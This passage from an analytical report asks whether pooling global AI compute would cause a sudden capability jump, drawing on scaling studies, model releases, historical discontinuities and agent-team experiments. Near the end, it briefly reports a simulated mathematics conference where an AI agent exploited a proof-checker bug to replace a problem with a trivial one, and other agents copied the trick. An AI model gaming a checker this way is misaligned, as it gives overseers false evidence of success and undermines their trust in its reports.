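Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates most of the jumps. They found that over 92 per cent of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, involved one of two scores. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. Under the second score, a model choosing between two options can go from 10 to 49 per cent confidence in the right one and still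 score zero.

When the researchers rescored the same answers by counting wrong digits instead of wrong sums, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. The apparent jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under a score that measures how much probability the model gives to the right option. The researchers also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

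For many purposes, though, the harsh score is the right one. A bridge design with one fatal mistake is useless, and a computer program may fail because of a single wrong character. Extra compute could therefore have sudden practical effects even if every underlying skill improves gradually. These effects are a poor model for a jump that surprises everyone, because someone who tracks the underlying error could often predict them.

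The way abilities are scored doesn't explain every sudden improvement. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once a model's training loss falls below a certain level, and that smoother scores don't remove this turning point. If loss determines when these abilities appear, pooled compute would bring a model to that level sooner, but so would better algorithms.

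Chance explains some of the remaining jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, they split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average rose gradually because the share of successful models was growing all along. The two groups remained distinct under a smooth measure of error.

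Zhao and colleagues saw the same split in a real language model. They reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 80 times and retrained it each time on news articles mixed with 10 per cent MMLU questions. Some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others never did, whereas a model three times as large learned it every time. More compute seems to improve the odds of acquiring a skill. A developer that used the whole pool for one run would get a single result, which could fall above or below the average curve.

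Warning signs can also precede sharp changes in ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined Pythia, a public family of small models with saved copies from many stages of training. Between about 1 and 2 billion tokens of training, the models abruptly became able to continue a random sequence they had already seen. Before that, an internal pattern that this skill depends on had reached roughly ten times its normal strength. In four of five groups of models, this pattern gave an earlier warning than the loss (the model's prediction error) did. The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about whether such changes could be foreseen in a model with trillions.

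Particular abilities are still hard to predict, even with these methods. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably, and concludes that better scoring reduces the irregularity without eliminating it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes forecasts of loss that extend to about twenty times the compute of the models they are based on, which would cover the ninefold increase but not the 110-fold one. Surprises on individual tasks are therefore likely in a pooled run, although the studies contain no example in which nearly all abilities rose at once.

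### The length of tasks a model can complete

Loss is a poor measure of practical usefulness, so METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this horizon grows when training compute increases but the algorithms stay the same. Of the published results, this estimate comes closest to testing the strict version of the claim.

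They used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that the company trained in nearly the same way. For most comparisons, they inferred horizons from the models' scores on other tests. For Llama, they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and test.

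The raw data roughly followed a straight line on logarithmic scales but flattened at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained its small and large models on the same text, which left the large ones with too little for their size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to replace each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. The single slope then explained 95 per cent of the variation within the groups, up from 91 per cent.

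The corrected slope is an elasticity of 0.454, so the time horizon grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454. A 9-fold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.7, and a 110-fold increase multiplies it by about 8.4.

How much ordinary progress this represents depends on the doubling time assumed. Whitfill and colleagues used seven months, the average for 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 89 days for the period since 2024, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave roughly four months.

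| Increase in compute | Growth in time horizon | Months of progress if horizons double every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 2.7× | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 110-fold | 8.4× | 22 | 12 | 9 |

A pooled run would take at least four months, including trials. At the fastest of these rates, ordinary progress would lengthen horizons about 2.6-fold in that time, almost as much as the ninefold increase in compute would. The 110-fold increase would put the developer further ahead, but much of that increase would come from chips the leading developers already have.

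The evidence for these estimates is thin. Whitfill and colleagues call it consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it covers only two model families. Both date from 2024, before developers used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. The largest Llama model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of the pooled run's compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that further training after the main run can change test scores considerably, so models with the same main training compute can differ a good deal in ability.

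Even after the correction, a curve that flattens as compute grows fitted the data slightly better than a straight line, explaining 97 per cent of the variation. If the elasticity had fallen to 0.3 by the time a developer pooled the chips, the 110-fold increase in compute would lengthen the horizon only about fourfold, and the ninefold increase would less than double it.

A theoretical argument supports a constant elasticity. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, as a constant elasticity would produce if algorithms also improved steadily. Whitfill and colleagues derive this from a model in which the compute available for experiments determines how quickly algorithms improve. The model assumes there is no software intelligence explosion, so their forecasts can't count as evidence against one. The elasticity itself comes from comparing models trained with similar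 algorithms and doesn't need that assumption.

In May 2026, METR said its tasks could reliably measure horizons up to about 16 hours. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, nine times the compute would extend the horizon to about 43 hours, roughly one working week, and 110 times would extend it to about 135 hours, a little over three working weeks. If the elasticity stayed at 0.454, reaching 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one expert's work, would take more than 6 million times the original compute. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence higher, at tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years.

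## What happened when training compute rose sharply

Scaling experiments keep the method fixed but mostly use small models. Commercial models are trained with much more compute, but their developers usually changed the method as they increased it. The release that comes closest to showing the effect of compute alone is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4 and performed roughly in line with the trend among other models. Six months later GPT-5 outperformed it, probably with less training compute.

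The table shows the main cases since 2020. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The GPT-3 figure comes from *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow.

| Step | Training compute before (FLOP) | Training compute after (FLOP) | Multiple | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 3 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 70 | Nearly three years of better methods |
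| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^25 | About 2 × 10^26 | About 10 | Two years of better methods, but no long reasoning |
| Grok 2 to Grok 3 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 15 | Six months of better methods |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.1 | Ten times as much reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | About 2 × 10^26 | Probably less | Below 1 | Much more training in reasoning, on a smaller model |

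The most celebrated improvement came with GPT-4, which used 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5, an intermediate model, on most benchmarks and could turn a hand-drawn sketch into a working website. But too much else changed between 2020 and 2023 to say how much of the improvement came from compute.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presents it as a step in scaling up both pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) and post-training (the further training that makes a model useful). It didn't use the reasoning methods of late 2024, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, so it is the best public test of extra training compute.

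The estimate that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's training compute is fairly well supported. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes it from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access to the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, those ranges give 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4's total.

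Epoch AI lists a much lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make the step only threefold. But it inferred that figure from the model's test scores, using the scores of models whose compute is known. Such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also can't be used to measure what compute achieves, because they are based on an assumed relationship between compute and test scores.

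To estimate what a tenfold increase in compute should achieve, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months of 2024, so differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the resulting trend. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also said that the model matched expectations for the next order of magnitude, although he had an interest in saying so.

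The gains were uneven across tests. Weights & Biases, which sells tools to AI developers, compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model of 2024. The score rose from 53.6 to 71.4 per cent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and from 38.2 to 62.5 per cent on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge. Wrong answers therefore fell by almost two-fifths on both. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the score rose only from 30.7 to 38.0 per cent, so failures fell by about a tenth.

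o3-mini, a cheap reasoning model, beat GPT-4.5 on GPQA with 79.7 per cent but scored only 15 per cent on SimpleQA. Extra pre-training seems to have given GPT-4.5 a great deal of knowledge, while training in reasoning helped o3-mini more with hard problems. Customers mostly wanted a model that was good at hard problems. GPT-4.5 cost ten to fifteen times as much per token as GPT-4o, and within two months OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he thinks OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw that as a disaster.

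GPT-4.5 disappointed people partly because OpenAI had released a string of improved models since GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 had followed GPT-3.5 directly. Karpathy also recalled that clear examples of GPT-4 beating GPT-3.5 had been hard to find at first.

GPT-4.5's development was slow by the standards of a fast takeoff. Epoch AI thinks the training run lasted from about May to September 2024, so the model reached users about nine months after the run began. OpenAI also had to rebuild part of its training software. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to train across several. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes him as saying that the next tenfold increase would require fault tolerance.

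### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Elon Musk's xAI increased training compute even more abruptly. Grok 3, released in the same month as GPT-4.5, took about 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that Grok 3 was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Grok 3's training compute did not put xAI far ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also came out that February and had used less than a tenth as much. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) counts it among the state-of-the-art models of the period. A developer with a tenfold advantage in training compute could therefore fail to gain a large lead. The comparison doesn't measure how much Grok 3 improved on Grok 2, since Anthropic may have had better methods.

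xAI turned to reinforcement learning with Grok 4 in July 2025. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute for this as it had for Grok 3. According to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), xAI used the same amount of compute on pre-training.

Equal spending should have nearly doubled the total, yet Epoch AI's estimates for the two models differ by only about 10 per cent. One possible reason is that chips complete fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning, so equal chip time adds far fewer FLOP. The estimate for Grok 4 is also rough. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

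xAI's best result for Grok 4 was 44.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, against 26.9 per cent for its nearest rival. Grok 4 also got a perfect score on a mathematics competition, which TBPN Digest took as a sign that the questions had leaked into its training data. At most, then, Grok 4 suggests that ten times as much reinforcement learning can produce a large gain on some tests.

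### GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 but did better on many practical tasks, including coding and search. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. The publication Transformer calculates that GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP if it had followed that pattern.

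According to Epoch AI, until late 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to teach reasoning through larger-scale post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that had needed $200 million and $2 million. The saving varies by benchmark, and Epoch AI based its estimate on little data. But if the estimate is about right, this change of method was equivalent to the entire increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

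OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI believes the company lacked the time, the compute for the necessary experiments and enough suitable training problems. A pool of chips would have relieved the shortage of compute, but OpenAI would still have had to collect the problems and work out how to train such a large model on them.

GPT-5 fit a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. These figures exclude compute for experiments, on which developers were spending more and more. OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, nearly double the 2024 figure.

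### Steady progress on an index, sudden progress on tests

AI scores on some benchmarks rose from near zero to more than 60 per cent within about a year. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, and the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

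Overall progress hardly changed pace over the same period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimates of 14 to 15 for the trend since 2024.

The way the index works explains how both can happen. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a statistical method from school testing, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

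score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 157 and a steepness of 0.4. A model at 133 on the index would score less than 0.01 per cent, a model at 150 about 6 per cent and a model at 167 about 98 per cent. Each model is 17 points above the previous one, but nearly all the gain in score comes between the second and the third. Benchmark designers aim for problems just beyond the reach of current models, so models often start near the steep part of a new test's curve.

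FrontierMath rose about as much as it would in this example, but ARC-AGI-3 rose faster. At 15 points a year, the index would have risen only about seven points between March and September. To explain ARC-AGI-3's gain, the benchmark would need to be roughly twice as steep as the one in the example. Alternatively, models may have improved faster at this kind of task than in general.

Part of the change in scores on both tests did not come from training. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems, so the early and late scores come from slightly different tests. On the day Astra launched, the ARC Prize Foundation also tested it with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, with no change to the model or its training compute.

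Points on the index have no natural meaning outside the benchmarks, so a steady rise doesn't prove that models become more useful at a steady rate. An average can also hide a jump in one field. When Epoch AI built a version of the index from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend.

### A possible break in the trend

Claude Mythos Preview may also have broken the overall trend, at least among Anthropic's own models. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, describes Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which is based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its earlier leading models and another to those of the later ones. The second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three models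 marked the start of the later period.

The range is wide because each line includes only models that set a new record for Anthropic, which leaves few points. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic says a different reasonable selection of tests could raise or lower its score. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the older trend, within the margin of error. So far, this looks more like one unusually strong model than a lasting change of pace.

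Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. The researchers involved told the company in interviews that earlier AI models had not helped them significantly. Anthropic concedes that this is the evidence it can least support in public, because it considers the research details sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information. It distinguishes human research from AI assistance but doesn't separate the effect of a better method from that of a larger training run, so the extra ability could have come from either.

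The same problem affects every closed model of 2026. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. But without a compute figure for Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of its 17-point gain over GPT-5 came from a larger training run. Inferring the compute from Astra's scores would again assume the answer. The steady index is also inconclusive, because it could reflect steady growth in compute or a burst of compute that made up for slower progress in methods.

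### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts began its study of discontinuities in past technologies with about ninety suggestions, many of them replies to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). It then examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. Ten events clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead of where its earlier rate of progress would have taken it. On average, such jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

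*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. In a few of them, someone simply built something much bigger. The height of the tallest structures rose from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years, and then Egypt built the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a large ship was a good idea. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, while the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building.

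Nuclear weapons combined a sudden increase in spending with a large increase in performance. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and the first bombs released about 4,500 times as much energy per unit of weight as TNT. But the money went toward exploiting nuclear fission, a newly discovered process, and no amount of spending on chemical explosives could have produced the same gain.

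AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of the 16 trends that measured size or another single feature of a product, and in none of the six that measured how well a product did its main job. Six trends are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the *Great Eastern*, whose owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The size of a training run is also a single feature. Pooling would certainly cause a jump in that size, which makes a jump in ability possible but doesn't guarantee one.

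Some of the other events show how gradual progress can cause a real jump. Early aeroplanes improved steadily but didn't speed up Atlantic crossings until 1919, when one flew across without stopping, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. An AI system might likewise improve at many parts of a job for years before it can do the whole job. Grace also noticed that sharp jumps often coincided with lasting changes in the rate of progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI might be followed by faster growth.

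The investigation included two AI trends, and neither jumped ten or more years ahead of its earlier course. Ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, which covered just two years.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The game of Go may be a better example of a jump in AI. In a list of research projects quoted in Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, AI Impacts calls recent Go programs a particularly important case to check, with an adjustment for hardware. The adjustment matters because DeepMind used both new methods and far more computing power than earlier developers of Go programs.

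In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) partly separated the effect of more hardware from that of better methods. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a search program to look ahead. On a single machine with eight graphics chips, it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version with 176 graphics chips won 77 per cent of its games against the single-machine version. Using 22 times as many graphics chips during play therefore made AlphaGo clearly stronger, but the single-machine version was already far ahead of other programs. Both versions used the same amount of compute in training, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of increasing it.

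AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself and needed no human games. Because it was better trained, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, even though it used 4 of Google's AI chips during play and the earlier version used 48.

AlphaZero comes closest to what people imagine as a fast takeoff. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) used 5,000 of Google's chips to generate its practice games. Starting from only the rules of chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, in four hours. The chips made that speed possible, but only because DeepMind already had an algorithm that could turn that much computing power into skill. Chess also allows unlimited practice, and every game ends with an indisputable result. A system learning medicine or management the same way would have to wait to see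 whether patients recovered or companies failed.

### From tenfold to a hundredfold

At the end of 2025, adding everyone else's chips to OpenAI's would have increased its compute about ninefold, close to the increases that produced GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Those increases led to better models but not to a takeoff, even though there was also some improvement in methods. A ninefold increase from a higher starting point could still turn out differently if ability rises more steeply with compute at that level.

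The 110-fold increase over Grok 4 would be like two such steps at once. The GPT series has made jumps of roughly this size before. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used 70 times as much as GPT-3. But OpenAI also changed its methods between models, and both increases were far below today's scale. No developer has published the results of a hundredfold increase made in one step with the method held fixed. Nor has anyone published both a compute figure and a measured result for a run between Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the pool's 5.5 × 10^28. Leading developers have probably trained models in the lower part of that range, so they may already know whether ability rises faster with compute there.

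## What running AI on the pooled machines would add

A developer that has finished training a model can use the same chips to run copies of it. With the rest of the world's chips as well, it could run millions of copies at once and start within days, instead of waiting months for a new model. If each copy could do an expert's job, the copies together would have far more working time than the human teams that Genewein and colleagues use to define superintelligence. But in experiments with up to 100 agents, the gains from adding agents shrank quickly as the number grew, and on some tasks extra agents made the result worse.

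### How many copies the pool could run

Generating one token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses for that token, called an active parameter. For example, each copy of a model with one trillion active parameters needs 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second to produce 100 tokens a second. The 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 would supply 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP per second at 10 per cent utilisation, enough for eight million copies. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

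| Change to the example | Simultaneous copies |
|---|---|
| None | 8 million |
| OpenAI's chips alone (1.74 million) | 870,000 |
| All chips sold by mid-2026 (31 million) | 15.5 million |
| 30 per cent utilisation | 24 million |
| 100 billion active parameters | 80 million |
| 21 trillion active parameters | 380,000 |
| 1,000 tokens a second per copy | 800,000 |

The number of copies is so large because training has to process trillions of tokens in a few months, while a single copy produces only a few million a day. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), a forum post by devrandom, applies this to Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on about 24,000 chips. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each copy produces 40, those chips could run 1.2 million copies of the finished model.

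Training on a token takes three times as much computation as generating one. If the chips are equally efficient at both jobs, then

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time × tokens per second per copy)

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model takes proportionally more computing power both to train and to run. A pool that can train a model on 430 trillion tokens in 100 days can run 1.5 million copies of it at 100 tokens a second. At 10 per cent utilisation, rather than the 40 per cent assumed for training, the number falls to about 380,000, as in the table. A developer that used the whole pool to train the largest possible model could therefore run fewer copies of it than OpenAI could run of the trillion-parameter model on its own chips.

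Memory also limits the number of copies. A model with a trillion active parameters may have several trillion in total, and the chips must store all of them. Five trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 5 terabytes, or the memory of 63 H100s. Hundreds of copies can share one stored set, but each copy also needs its own record of the text it is working on. In the example, 1,000 H100s would run 500 copies, with about 150 gigabytes left for each copy's record.

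The speed at which chips read their memory is a tighter limit. To produce 100 tokens a second, they have to read the model and every copy's record 100 times a second. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, which leaves room for at most 57 gigabytes of records. If each copy's record were twice as large, the pool could run only half as many copies.

### Whether many copies amount to a superintelligence

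Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is a mind that is as fast as a human one and vastly smarter.

Pooling mainly helps with the collective form. Even without the pool, a copy running at 100 tokens a second writes about 75 times as fast as a person who types 60 words a minute. Spreading one copy over more chips makes it faster only until the delays between chips take up most of the time. In Epoch AI's example model with 120 layers, each token requires 240 multiplications in a row, at 9 millionths of a second each, so a copy could produce no more than about 460 tokens a second, however many chips it had.

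Fifty thousand experts, the group size Genewein and colleagues have in mind, would do 500,000 years of work in ten years. To count as a superintelligence, a collective of AI copies would have to outdo them in about one year. If each copy did as much as one expert, eight million copies would match the experts' total in 23 days, and OpenAI's 870,000 copies would match it in seven months. So if only the quantity of expert work mattered, the leading developer could reach superintelligence without pooling anything.

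Organisations made up of AI copies would also have advantages that human organisations lack. A developer can train one copy as a specialist and then duplicate it with everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee, so a large organisation would need fewer layers of management.

But a large group of weaker workers may be no substitute for one stronger worker. One commenter on devrandom's post says that, so far, 100,000 copies of GPT-4 working together don't seem to be as smart as a hypothetical GPT-7 would be. The commenter expects groups of AIs to resemble human organisations, which get much more done than one person but aren't much smarter. Another commenter points out that the world already has eight billion human minds. Devrandom replies that people are poorly organised and have to keep a civilisation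 running, while the copies could concentrate on a single goal.

Identical copies are also likely to share blind spots. Trammell (2026) suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack necessary concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. More copies of the model would lack the same concepts. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, but that would take new training methods.

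*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-sol at equal cost. One task was to translate the proof of Carleson's theorem, a difficult result, into a form that a computer can check. A single GPT-5.6-sol agent did better than a team of ten small ones. But when the researchers spent the same amount on eight such teams as on five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the best team scored 52.0 out of 100 and the best GPT-5.6-sol agent scored 47.9. The teams won on four of the eight tasks compared in this way. Running more agents can therefore make up for some lack of ability, at least where a computer can score every attempt and pick the best.

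### Longer thinking and repeated attempts

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt has the same probability p of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each copy makes one attempt at a problem and succeeds with probability p. If p is one in 10,000, OpenAI's 870,000 copies would be almost certain to solve the problem, so the rest of the pool would add almost nothing. If p is one in ten million, the chance of solving it would rise from 8 per cent with OpenAI's copies to 55 per cent with eight million. If p is one in ten billion, even eight million copies would have less than a one in 1,000 chance. Having nine times as many copies therefore makes a large difference only for problems within a fairly narrow range of difficulty.

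On tasks with graded scores, the gains level off early. Wang and colleagues gave agents 12 hours for each of 12 long tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips and finding ways to exploit flaws in a web browser. The best of 50 independent agents achieved between 81 and 100 per cent of the improvement that 100 agents achieved. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score is approximately

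average + standard deviation × √(2 ln N)

The first ten attempts raise the expected best score to about 1.5 standard deviations above the average of a single attempt. Going from 870,000 attempts to eight million would add only 0.4 standard deviations. The formula shows how slowly the benefit grows, although the real scores often departed from a bell curve, and a formula checked on about 100 attempts may fail for millions.

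A model can also think for longer about one attempt instead of making more. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared the two methods in competitive programming, testing separate attempts against rounds of checking and revising a single answer. Revision scored higher for any given number of tokens, at about 0.49 against 0.45 for 160,000 tokens. Its gains eventually levelled off, and the best results came from combining the methods, with 16 rounds of revision in each of 16 parallel attempts and up to 7.6 million tokens in all. Extra chips help mainly with separate attempts, so a pool is better suited to the method that scored lower for the same number of tokens.

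Working longer doesn't always help either. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, classifying the nodes of a network, agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared their findings for six hours used the same computing time as one twelve-hour run and raised the average by 5.4 points.

All these methods need a way to recognise a good answer that stays reliable over a large number of attempts. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly to other agents, although some protested and tried to alert the organisers. With millions of copies at work, at least one is more likely to find a flaw like this, and its false solution may then look like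 the best one.

### Many agents on one task

Agents can also share what they learn while they work. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, team members had no assigned roles but could post notes to a shared forum. The best of ten teams scored 27 per cent higher, on average, than the best of 100 agents working alone. The benefit was greatest on tasks where single agents rarely succeeded. On the Carleson task, for example, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 and the best team scored 54.8.

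On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100, it did worse than a team of 64. The best of ten teams of ten scored 8 to 30 per cent higher than the team of 100. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 also did worse than 100 agents who never communicated. Large groups tend to converge on one approach, and a single large team gets only one chance to pick a good one. A developer with eight million copies might therefore do better to run 800,000 teams of ten than one large organisation. But most of those teams would repeat one another's work, and only the best result would count.

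A group's performance also depends on whether the task divides into separate parts. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same total compute for each. On financial analysis, where agents can investigate separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent. Each team member had only part of the token budget and had to condense what it knew into messages to the others.

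Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, because the remaining room for improvement was too small to make up for the overhead of coordination. Kim and colleagues found that errors spread much further when agents worked independently than when a coordinator checked their results. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, got worse results when they put one agent in charge of assigning the work. The best way to organise a team evidently depends on the task. Kim and colleagues held total compute fixed, so their results show what is lost by dividing up a given amount of it. A pool would add compute, so its teams could tolerate some waste.

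Commercial coding agents show similar differences between tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, gave 354 programming tasks to Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, with and without the ability to create helpers that work in parallel. Averaged over the three products, helpers lowered the share of software tests passed by 8.3 percentage points on the smallest of the long projects and raised it by 4.3 points on the largest. On short repairs to existing software, helpers did not improve Codex's success rate and cut Claude Code's from 83 to 59 per cent.

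The helpers rarely saved time. Work with helpers used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens and took longer on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. In one case, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. It handed the program's commands to 20 helpers and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Time ran out before it could check or combine their work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

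Li and colleagues identified 804 coordination failures. A third involved shared files, often with agents overwriting each other's work. Better software could prevent many of these mistakes, and the gains on large projects suggest it would be worth developing. But under the strict version of the claim, the developer would have to manage millions of copies with the techniques it already had.

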